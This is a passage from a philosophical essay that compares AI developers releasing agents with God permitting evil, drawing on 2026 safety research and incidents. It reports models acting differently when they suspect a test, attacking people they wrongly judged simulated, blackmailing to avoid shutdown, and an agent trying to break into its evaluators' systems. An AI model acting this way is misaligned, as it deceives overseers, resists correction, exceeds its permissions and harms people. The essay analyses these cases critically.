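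The evidence on consistency is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, reported that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The November figures for Mythos 5.2 were less reassuring. Based on measurements of internal activity, Anthropic concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) gives these figures in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and credits Anthropic with acknowledging that test awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but objects that it gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without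 that estimate, nobody outside the company can correct the test results to predict what the model will do in real use.

Another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), made a small attempt at such a measurement in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. On a task designed to tempt it, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have underestimated how often it cheated without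 the line by a factor of about five.

Even experts can disagree about what a good test result means. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they were aware of being tested. A low failure count is consistent with both explanations.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A developer therefore can't safely dismiss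 bad behaviour in a test because the model reasoned that the situation was a simulation. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment.

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works, which often reveals what it is about to do. But this source of knowledge is getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are declining, some faster than they had expected. Among other things, they measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student up to about six minutes. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the same student about 40 minutes.

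### Whether ignorance excuses the developer

A defender of AI developers could argue that if developers don't know what their agents will do, they may need less of an excuse than God does. God's foreknowledge helps make the problem of evil hard, because an all-knowing God would have created each murderer knowing about the murders. Similarly, a host who serves peanuts to a guest he knows is allergic does something much worse than a host who has no idea.

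This is right about blame for knowingly causing a particular harm. But not knowing about an allergy clears the host only if he had no reason to ask. Suppose he is cooking for 200 strangers. He doesn't know whether any of them is allergic, but he knows that some people are and that he hasn't checked, so he ought to ask, label the dishes or leave out the peanuts. If he does nothing and a guest dies, he has been negligent, meaning he failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken against that kind of risk. He can be negligent without having foreseen that guest's death, just as the manufacturer in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* could be negligent without having known about the snail.

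AI developers resemble the host with 200 strangers, because they know that they cannot foresee everything their agents will do. Taylor and colleagues write that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that their systems will always behave as intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent incidents had made it less certain. The company treated its uncertainty as a reason for more concern, which is hard to reconcile with using it as an excuse.

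If ignorance excused developers, they would have a reason to avoid learning about their models. A company that ran 30 tests would have a better defence than one that ran 3 million and found a problem.

Philosophers distinguish a justification, which shows that an act was right, from an excuse, which reduces the blame for an act that was wrong. A defender of the release argument needs a justification, because the argument concludes that developers may release their agents. Pleading ignorance can at most excuse a developer after something has gone wrong. A developer who says "we could not have known" also concedes that it did not know what it was permitting, and so failed the condition that was supposed to make its position like God's.

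People who know they can't foresee a harm can wait, run more tests or restrict what they release, and some have. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that before resuming them, the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Anthropic restricts access to its strongest models. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

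According to *claude mythos the system card*, a commentary on Anthropic's first Mythos model, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it did not know what it had made or what effect text on demand would have. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, so the delay looks unnecessary in hindsight, but OpenAI did not know that when it had to decide. The commentary describes the concern as highly reasonable at the time.

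A developer doesn't have to know everything before releasing a system. That requirement would have kept every new medicine and aircraft from the public. The reason for waiting is stronger when the possible harm is worse, when the developer would learn more in the meantime, and when people would lose less by the delay. There may be harms that no reasonable developer could have anticipated, and ignorance is a good excuse for those. But since the incidents of 2026, developers can hardly claim that they couldn't have anticipated an agent going beyond its task and interfering with a stranger's computer.

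### Open theism

Some theists, called open theists, believe that God does not know what people will freely choose. They still call God all-knowing, commonly because they think that until someone makes an undetermined choice, there is nothing to know. Swinburne's position is close to this. Open theists often cite the story in Genesis in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, stops him at the last moment and says "now I know that thou fearest God", as if the test had taught God something. More traditional readers take the words less literally.

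If open theism is true, God did not know what free people would choose and took a risk in making them, which brings God's position closer to an AI developer's. A defender of developers can then argue that God was permitted to take that risk, so not knowing what an agent will do cannot by itself make it wrong to release the agent. Open theism also weakens the charge that God is more culpable than a developer, because God would not have made anyone knowing for certain that they would commit murder. A critic of the comparison who relies only on God's foreknowledge has no answer to an open theist.

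But an open theist's God still knows everything about the past and the present, along with every possible outcome and how likely it is. If there were a definite probability *p* that people would do some kind of harm, God would know *p*. The developer has only the bound of 3/*n*, which doesn't hold if its agent behaves differently in tests than in use. Nobody could fool God by behaving well only when they suspected a test, since God would know about the suspicion and any plan to behave differently later.

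Open theists hold that God does not know future free choices because nothing could supply that knowledge. But somebody could find out much of what developers don't know, such as how a model handles a kind of task that nobody has tried, or whether it takes fewer shortcuts when its instructions mention a benchmark. More time and better tests would reduce this ignorance, so developers have a reason to delay. On their view, God had no such reason, because waiting longer to make people would not have revealed what they would freely choose.

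## What developers can control, and how their systems can harm them

God's knowledge would do little to protect the people at risk if God could not act on it. In classical theism, God can act on it at any time, and nobody can harm God in return. The release argument relies on both points. AI developers have much less power over their systems, and they lose most of it if they publish a system for others to download.

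### Starting with other people's writing

Unlike a God who creates from nothing, an AI developer has to work around flaws in the starting material. That material is an enormous body of human writing, which includes decades of science fiction about machines that turn on their makers.

This fiction probably contributed to one of the best-known failures of AI models, according to *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). In an earlier test, a model acting as an agent had access to a company's email, which revealed that an employee called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests of this kind.

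Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the behaviour: safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have taught it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned from human text. They came to favour the third. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools such as email. In a situation unlike these, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation because the safety training had been about how Claude should behave.

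A developer can therefore blame bad material, an excuse that is not open to God. But this excuse is weak once the developer knows about the flaw, because the developer is then responsible for whatever they build with that material.

### How far training can change a model

Developers can train a model further to correct what it learned from the text, and Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in three invented scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Amounts of training data below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

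| Extra training | Amount of data | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

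The 15% is perhaps the most surprising figure, because each of about 10,000 examples showed the model resisting a temptation very like the ones in the tests, yet they removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The advice data worked best for its size, even though conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice looked quite unlike the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

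Those principles come from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents persisted through a later stage of training, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores.

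These are large improvements, but a model that still chooses blackmail in 19% of trials is far from doing what its maker wants. The study also gives a reason to distrust the best scores: a developer can train away the behavior that testers look for without removing its cause. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such imitations.

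Other researchers have had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents meant to make it either better or worse aligned. The bad documents made it behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, whether the documents were good or bad made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be right, but a developer reading them could not be confident that the method would work on its own model.

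In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Work on Claude's character often affects its behaviour in only a narrow range of situations. This is hard to reconcile with the effects of the advice data, which carried over to very different tests. Perhaps only the best methods carry over.

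Plantinga's God cannot guarantee good behaviour either, but that limit is logical, so practice would not help. Developers are limited by their skill, which they can improve. Better data took Claude Sonnet 4 from 22% to about 1%. A developer therefore has to explain why it released an agent instead of waiting until it knew how to train a better one.

### Taking a model back

The philosopher Geach argued in *Omnipotence* (1973) that every power a creature has comes from God and lasts only as long as God wills. His example is Nebuchadnezzar, the king of Babylon in the Book of Daniel, who learned that he needed God's favour to keep his wits even long enough to finish a blasphemous sentence.

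A developer has a modest version of this power when it offers a model as a hosted service, running on computers it owns or rents. It can ban a user, add a safeguard or turn the whole service off. But switching a model off does not undo what it has already done, and somebody has to notice the problem first. Anthropic took more than half a year to notice the one involving its cybersecurity tests.

Publishing the weights gives up even this much control. The Chinese company Moonshot AI first offered its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services, then released the weights within two weeks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026 and said the weights would follow by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they then appeared on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. After that, Moonshot could still close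 its own service, but it could no longer withdraw the model from every user, because anyone with a copy could keep using it.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to limit this ability before release by removing data related to hacking from the model's training material and practice tasks, while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

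*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how Moonshot's models scored on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking data solved 90.5%, and the released version, trained without that data, solved 81%. Removing the data therefore took away 9.5 points of a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. Much of the skill needed for hacking seems to come with the skill of writing software, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model it was selling to programmers.

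There is a reasonable case for publishing the weights anyway. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. An open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro may have given criminals little they could not get elsewhere. Few people could run it at home, because the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far too much for an ordinary home computer's graphics card, according to a Chinese news report (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

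These points affect how much harm the release is likely to do, and they may be enough to justify it, but they do not give Moonshot back its control. An organisation with enough computers can keep the file for years and train the model further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot took out. If somebody discovers a dangerous fault next year, Moonshot can publish a warning and a better version, but it cannot correct the copies that other people hold. In Genesis, God regrets having made human beings and sends a flood to start again with one family, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot start again.

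### Making something that you cannot control

Mackie raised a related puzzle about God, which he called the paradox of omnipotence, in the same 1955 paper that set out the contradiction between God and evil. He asked whether an all-powerful being can make things that it cannot afterwards control. Either answer seems to show that the being is not all-powerful, because it either cannot make such things or cannot control them once it has made them.

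Mackie argued against the free-will defence that if people are free in the sense that even God cannot control their wills, God stopped being all-powerful when people came into existence. A believer can reply that God could control people but chooses not to. Mackie then asks why God does not step in when someone is about to choose badly.

Mackie also suggested a way to make the idea of omnipotence consistent, by distinguishing the power to act from the power to decide what powers other things will have. A God with unlimited power of the second kind could make independent beings. God would then no longer have unlimited power to act, because God could not control them.

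Geach answers that Christians only ever needed to say that God is almighty, meaning that God has power over all things, and not that God can do everything. His example is making a thing that its maker cannot afterwards destroy. Some human beings have done this, but if God did it, there would be something God could not destroy. Geach therefore accepts that there are possible feats God cannot perform.

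The paradox doesn't arise for developers. Nobody thinks they are all-powerful, so they can make something they cannot control without contradiction. Mackie himself pointed out that it makes sense to say a mechanic has made a machine he can't control. Moonshot did something close to this when it published K3.1 Pro. If God's power is the kind Geach describes, God has never been in this position, so the fact that God was allowed to create people cannot show that Moonshot was allowed to put itself there.

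Geach also explains why this matters to Christians, who trust God's promise to rescue the human race. If God were not almighty, he writes, God might "sincerely promise, but find fulfilment beyond his power". People might prove impossible to reform, and might destroy themselves through war or pollution before God could save them. A developer that promises its agents will not hurt anyone is in this position. Its staff may be sincere, but keeping the promise still depends on how well the training carries over to new situations and on what other people do with the model.

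### Wiener's game between a creator and its creature

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he asks whether a creator can play a real game against its own creature. He finds such a game in the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, where the Devil, whom God made according to orthodox Jewish and Christian belief, competes with God for Job's soul or the souls of mankind. If God is all-powerful and all-knowing, only a fool would play against him, yet the Devil is supposed to be clever. If God really had to fight to put down the rebel angels, then he was very strong but not all-powerful, and Satan might have won the throne of heaven.

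Wiener took the second possibility seriously. He thought words like "omnipotence" express reverence and cause trouble when people reason with them as if they were exact. He compared asking whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift with trying to divide infinity by infinity. As *x* and *y* both grow without limit, *x*/*y* tends to 1 if *y* = *x* but to 0 if *y* = *x*², so "infinity divided by infinity" has no single value. He preferred to study a creator whose limits nobody doubts, the inventor of a game-playing machine.

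Wiener's example is a program by A. L. Samuel of IBM that plays checkers (draughts). In Wiener's description, such a program scores each legal move by adding up several weighted advantages, such as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces remain. Suppose that one move rates 2 for command, 5 for mobility and 3 for pieces, while another rates 4, 1 and 2. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the first move wins by 50 to 48. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, the second wins by 47 to 41. The program reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to favour positions that usually led to wins, so its play gradually changes.

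Samuel wrote the method but did not foresee all the habits the program would pick up. After a day or so of practice, it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable time. Wiener observes that Samuel would have won easily if he had foreseen everything. So a limited creator can play a real game against its creature and lose.

Samuel was no expert at checkers, as he admitted, but with more instruction and practice he learned to beat the program again. This is encouraging, but his situation was very easy to recover from. Losing a game did him no harm, he could always start another, and the program was weak enough for an amateur to overtake. A developer whose agent has leaked thousands of medical records cannot undo the leak.

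Wiener then retells old stories about magic that gets out of control. A fisherman frees a jinni from a jar, learns that the jinni means to kill him, and tricks it into climbing back in. A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, forgets the words that stop it, and nearly drowns before his master returns. In "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it from the factory where their son has just died in an accident. Wiener argues that magic gives people exactly what they ask for, which may be very different from what they intended. The stories also show how important it is to have a way to recover. The fisherman saves himself with a trick and the apprentice is rescued by his master, but the couple's second wish only brings something to their door that they dare not let in.

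Wiener also notes that a machine outside a person's control can be convenient, because someone facing a dangerous decision may want to put the responsibility on chance, on superiors, or on "a mechanical device which one cannot fully understand". He compares this to castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first. So a developer's lack of control may be partly its own choice, and we should ask whether the developer could have kept more control.

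In *God and Gamesmanship*, a reply to Wiener, Struckmeyer (1971) remarks that it is hard to say what losing would mean for God. He supposes it would include having some wishes frustrated, such as the wish that everyone repent. A believer in free will can accept that God sometimes loses in this way. But someone who refuses to repent does not injure God, take over heaven, or reduce God's power.

Developers can suffer the same mild kind of loss when an agent ignores an instruction, and the kind Wiener imagined in heaven if an agent gains control of the systems they would use to stop it. The model that tried to get into AISI's testing systems was targeting equipment that belonged to its supervisors. The second kind of loss matters most for the release argument, because a maker that has lost control of its own systems can no longer limit the harm.

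Basing the release argument on Wiener's limited God would make the comparison with developers closer, but would give us less reason to accept that God was permitted to take the risk. If God took a real risk of losing to the Devil, and was right to take it, then perhaps developers may take risks too. But Swinburne justified God's permission partly by God's ability to limit suffering and make up for it after death, and a God who might lose could not guarantee either. People could then fairly ask whether God should have taken the risk at all.

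### Companies that do not outlive their products

A developer can also fail without its AI turning against it. Character.AI, an AI companion service, was once worth more than $1 billion. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and in October 2026 it announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

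In announcing the auction result, Character.AI said that the service will stay open and that the buyer will receive users' data, except the accounts and data of anyone under 18. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026), the attorneys general had objected to selling the conversations. Users had told their companions things on the understanding that Character.AI held the records, which may now belong to another company.

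A company can cease to exist, like the old god in Philo's list of possible makers. A developer may promise to monitor a model, to retire it if it becomes unsafe or to pay the people it harms. If the company fails, someone else has to keep those promises, and may lack the money or the will to do so. If the company has published the weights, people may keep using its models long after it is gone. Believers don't have this worry about God, who cannot cease to exist or hand the world over to someone else.

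### Caution and self-protection

Developers' vulnerability might seem to count in their favour. If their systems caused a disaster that killed everyone, the developers would die too. People usually take more care when they will suffer from their own mistakes. For the same reason, passengers might prefer a pilot who is on board to one who flies the plane from an office.

But the pilot's interests match the passengers' because they would all die in the same crash. A company usually bears only part of the loss. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, and releasing its agent early would bring in $50 million but carry a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, and it comes out $40 million ahead on average. Everyone else has an expected loss of nearly $1 billion. Owners who are careful with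 their own money could therefore still choose to release the agent.

The fear of losing can also make a company hurry. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had achieved. On December 3, 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If anyone can download a similar product three months later, a company has a strong reason to sell its own as soon as possible, even if another month of testing would make it safer. God has no competitors, so competition could not have rushed the creation of human beings.

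People may protect themselves against something that threatens them, including something they made. If an agent tries to break into its developer's computers, the developer may cut off its access and shut it down without first showing that this is best for the agent. Even if AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, a developer could defend much of its monitoring and confinement as self-protection. God could not justify restraining people this way, because no human can endanger God.

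However, self-protection is a reason to keep control of an agent, and the release argument needs a reason to let it go. A developer that confines a model because it fears the model might harm its own staff has admitted that the model may be dangerous to others as well. It would be odd to take that danger seriously for staff and then ask strangers to accept it. The developer also created the threat, so it is responsible for what the model does to others even if it has a right to protect itself. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger may defend himself when it attacks, but he is still responsible if it escapes.

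Shelley's Victor Frankenstein acts on this reasoning, though late. The creature asks him for a companion and promises that the two will live far from people. Victor agrees and begins making her. Then he realizes that she will not have made that promise, and that the pair might have children who would threaten the human race. He can't be sure of any of this, but he knows he couldn't undo her creation once she was alive, so he destroys her before she is finished. The first creature is already free, and in revenge he kills Victor's closest friend and then his bride.

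## Moral goodness and the authority of a maker

A developer that can't foresee what its agent will do, and can't be sure of stopping it, might still ask people to trust its intentions. It might also say that it has the right to release the agent because it created it. The release argument needs both claims, because it requires a maker who is perfectly good and has the right to decide for the people at risk. Either can be true without the other. In Swinburne's dentist example, a stranger may be kinder than the child's parents and still have no right to order the filling, while selfish parents keep that right until a court takes it away.

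### Where God's goodness comes from

Swinburne argues that God must be good because God is all-knowing and perfectly free, an argument Luck (2024) summarises in *Freedom, AI and God*. An all-knowing being knows which of the actions open to it is morally best. A perfectly free being, in Swinburne's sense, cannot be swayed by non-rational influences such as fear or appetite, so it does what it judges best. A being with both qualities will therefore always do what is best.

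AI developers have neither quality, even when they mean well. Sincere people who don't know which action is best will sometimes choose a worse one, and people who do know may still do so because they are tired, flattered or afraid of losing their jobs. Competition also gives developers a reason to hurry, whether or not that is best for the people a product might injure.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that it will sometimes make mistakes, and asks Claude to object if the company wants something that seems wrong. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It names competition, shortage of time and money, and immature science as limits on how well it can treat Claude and everyone else, though it still accepts full responsibility for its actions. The God of classical theism could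 not truthfully admit to mistakes or limits like these.

Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, but it doesn't make the problem smaller, just as a surgeon who admits that the hospital rushes him doesn't make his patients any safer by saying so.

### The share sale and the statement against it

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors don't have to maximise profit, but they must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. People who bought at that valuation will want revenue to keep growing, and new models bring in much of it.

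The day before the sale, the Center and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It charges that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

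The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), rightly describes the signatories as a rare coalition. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl; Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the gloomiest writers on AI risk; and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) links Verdon to e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

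The signatories' agreement on this carries some weight because they agree on so little else. Still, they may have different reasons for signing, and some of them run AI companies. One signatory, Thomas Wolf, is a co-founder of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had named Hugging Face as an organisation the company was talking to about checking its work, so at least one of the critics comes from an organisation whose judgment Anthropic was willing to seek.

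Anthropic responds to the charge of racing, in the constitution and elsewhere, by saying it is making a bet that if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, it is better to have some developers at the front who care about safety than to leave the front to others. Staying at the front takes a lot of computing power, and therefore a lot of money.

The company can also point to some restraint. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", and he has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a committee of British MPs in the letter *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company has begun taking voluntary steps in this direction. On November 30, an MP asked the government about Anthropic's decision to pause the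 release of its next frontier model (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister's reply did not discuss the pause. If safety was the reason for the pause, a company with new shareholders gave up revenue to be cautious, which is better evidence of good intentions than any statement of principles.

The bet and the statement's main charge describe much the same conduct. Anthropic agrees that it is building a dangerous technology. The two sides dispute whether others would have built it as fast without Anthropic, whether Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, and whether it will stay careful as the pressure grows. Nobody can settle these questions by examining the sincerity of its staff. The bet also has the weakness that every company can make it. Several rivals may each believe they are the most careful, and they can't all be right.

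God could not have reasoned this way. In classical theism, there was no other creator who would have made worse human beings if God had made none. The bet may be a good reason to build AI, but the comparison with God doesn't support it.

### A God without duties

The argument so far has assumed that God is good in roughly the way that a person is, only perfectly. Herbert McCabe and Brian Davies, Dominican thinkers who follow Aquinas, argue against this assumption, McCabe in *God Matters* (1987) and Davies in *The Reality of God and the Problem of Evil* (2006).

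When people call someone morally good, they usually mean that she has the virtues human beings need or does what her position requires. People need courage because they face danger, and fairness because they live among others with claims of their own. A doctor has duties to her patients because she has taken them on. God faces no danger and is not a member of a community, since God is the reason there are any communities. On this view, God is good because God is the source of everything good, but it makes no sense to call God well or badly behaved. Believers therefore don't need to find a morally sufficient reason for God to permit evil. Davies thinks that philosophers who try to supply one, including Swinburne, have turned God into a very large person.

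If this is right, the release argument fails at its first step, the claim that God *may* allow human beings to do harm. That claim assumes God has met a moral standard that a developer might also meet. Anything without duties, such as a hurricane, is free in a thin sense to do whatever it does, but a company lacks that freedom because it has duties.

Many believers will find the view hard to accept. The Bible calls God just and faithful, and in Genesis, before God destroys Sodom, Abraham asks, "Shall not the Judge of all the earth do right?" Davies and McCabe can reply, with Aquinas, that such words apply to God only by analogy. But their view also creates a problem for some critics of AI developers, who use the creator analogy to warn that makers have duties to what they make. If God has no duties, these critics will have to base their argument on the duties of parents instead.

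### What a benefactor may do

Suppose Swinburne is correct that God does need a right to let people suffer. Swinburne models this right on the more limited one that parents have as their child's benefactors, and how much a benefactor may ask depends on how much he gave. Parents may ask an elder daughter to give up some evenings to look after her brother, but they may not sell her kidney to pay for his schooling. God gave her everything, so he may ask much more of her.

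Gifts may not work this way. If a rich woman pays for a village well, she does not gain a right to pollute the water one day a year, even if the villagers would still be better off than before she came. Giving something away usually ends the giver's claim to it. Swinburne could answer that God never gives life away once and for all, because God keeps each person in existence from moment to moment and every day is a further gift. This may rescue God's right, but it relies on something that no human benefactor does.

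It is easier to see what might pass to developers if we set out the relationships side by side.

| Source of the right | God and a person | Parents and their child | Developer and its AI system | Developer and a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing into existence | Entirely | In part | Yes, with other people's materials | No |
| Keeping in existence | At every moment | During childhood | While it runs the computers | No |
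| Giving what is good in life | All of it | Much of it | Unclear whether anything is good for it | A little at most |

The last column matters most for the release argument, and it is almost empty. A developer may have done a stranger some good, perhaps by helping her doctor find a tumour. But human benefactors don't gain the right to endanger people, even when the benefit is enormous. A scientist whose vaccine saved a million lives has no right to secretly test the next one on ten of the survivors. If the stranger paid for what she received, she doesn't even owe the developer gratitude.

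The developer has more of a claim over the AI system itself. If the system has no interests, the claim is ordinary ownership, which can be explained without theology. If it does have interests, the developer's position is something like a parent's and may carry duties. Madero (2025), in *The algorithm and the almighty*, argues that by making systems capable of being harmed, people would take on moral burdens like those religious thinkers have traditionally attributed to God.

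However, even complete authority over an agent would not give a developer authority over the people the agent meets. Similarly, a father's broad authority over his son does not let him decide that the neighbours' daughter should run the risk of the boy hitting her.

Anthropic does not claim a creator's rights over Claude. The constitution asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's oversight, and says Anthropic has this role because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom or virtue. This basis for authority is more modest than a creator's, and better, because a legislature could change the arrangement or give the oversight to someone else.

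### Lem's programmer

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem considered the question from the maker's side in "Non Serviam" (1971). The title is Latin for "I will not serve", words that tradition gives to Satan. The story is a review of an imaginary scientific book by a Professor Dobb, who has created minds inside a computer. These "personoids" have no bodies and live in a world made of mathematics. Over many generations they develop languages and philosophies, and Dobb listens as they argue about whether anybody made them. One of them reasons that a creator who left his existence in doubt could not justly reward the personoids who believed in him and punish those who didn't.

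Dobb could settle the argument whenever he liked. He could announce himself, build an afterlife and admit only those who had worshipped him. He thinks this would be shameful, because making the personoids gives him no claim to their love or service. All he can do for them is put off the day when his university, which pays for the electricity, tells him to end the experiment.

Dobb has far more power over his creatures' world than any AI developer has over ours. If he is right, even complete power over the minds one has made does not earn their worship, though a believer can still say that perfect goodness would. Dobb also gives up little by declining to rule as a god, since he goes on listening and keeps the machine running, and his superiors can still switch it off.

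### Power that nobody can contest

An objection from political philosophy is that a perfectly good God with all the rights Swinburne describes might still leave human beings in a bad position. In Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the people affected have no control over it, and it need not be cruel or even unwelcome. A slave whose master has never given her an order she disliked is still a slave, because he could give one tomorrow.

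The Book of Job contains an early version of the complaint. God lets Satan test Job's loyalty by killing his children and covering him with sores. Job protests that he can't get a fair hearing, because God is both his accuser and his judge, and nobody is above the two of them. The complaint would hold even if all of God's decisions were just, because people still could not limit, appeal against or escape God's power. On Pettit's definition God dominates everybody, and if domination is always unjust, there is an injustice in the relationship however well God treats people. God's goodness may make their position worse, because anyone who accuses a perfectly good judge has to conclude that he himself is mistaken.

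Believers often say that God rules as a parent does, and that children are better off under their parents' power. But relatives and teachers can intervene against parents, and a court can remove a child from a violent home. Nobody can intervene against God, so people's safety depends entirely on his character, as a child's would if nobody could check the parents. Showing that people benefit from the arrangement does little to justify it, since a man imprisoned without trial may also eat better than he did at home.

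Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes a parallel argument about superintelligence. Many people who worry about AI hope to make a superintelligence friendly, but Sparrow argues that even a friendly one could do as it liked with us, and we would spend our lives trying not to annoy it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, once said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow objects that we would still be pets, even if our owners were kind.

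Sparrow argues that it would not be enough for a friendly AI to ask people what they wanted before acting. A government has to listen to its citizens, but they can also remove it if its reasons fail to convince them, and nobody could remove a superintelligence. The story of Sodom illustrates the difference. Abraham bargains with God over how many good people would be enough to save the city, and gets the number from fifty down to ten. God agrees each time, but Abraham cannot enforce the agreement and has no say in the count.

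Perhaps engineers could build the AI so that it could not want to harm us. Sparrow doubts that they could do this with a superintelligence, and wonders whether the result would still be an agent. He also thinks that making its motives permanent would be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might be wrong and we could not correct it.

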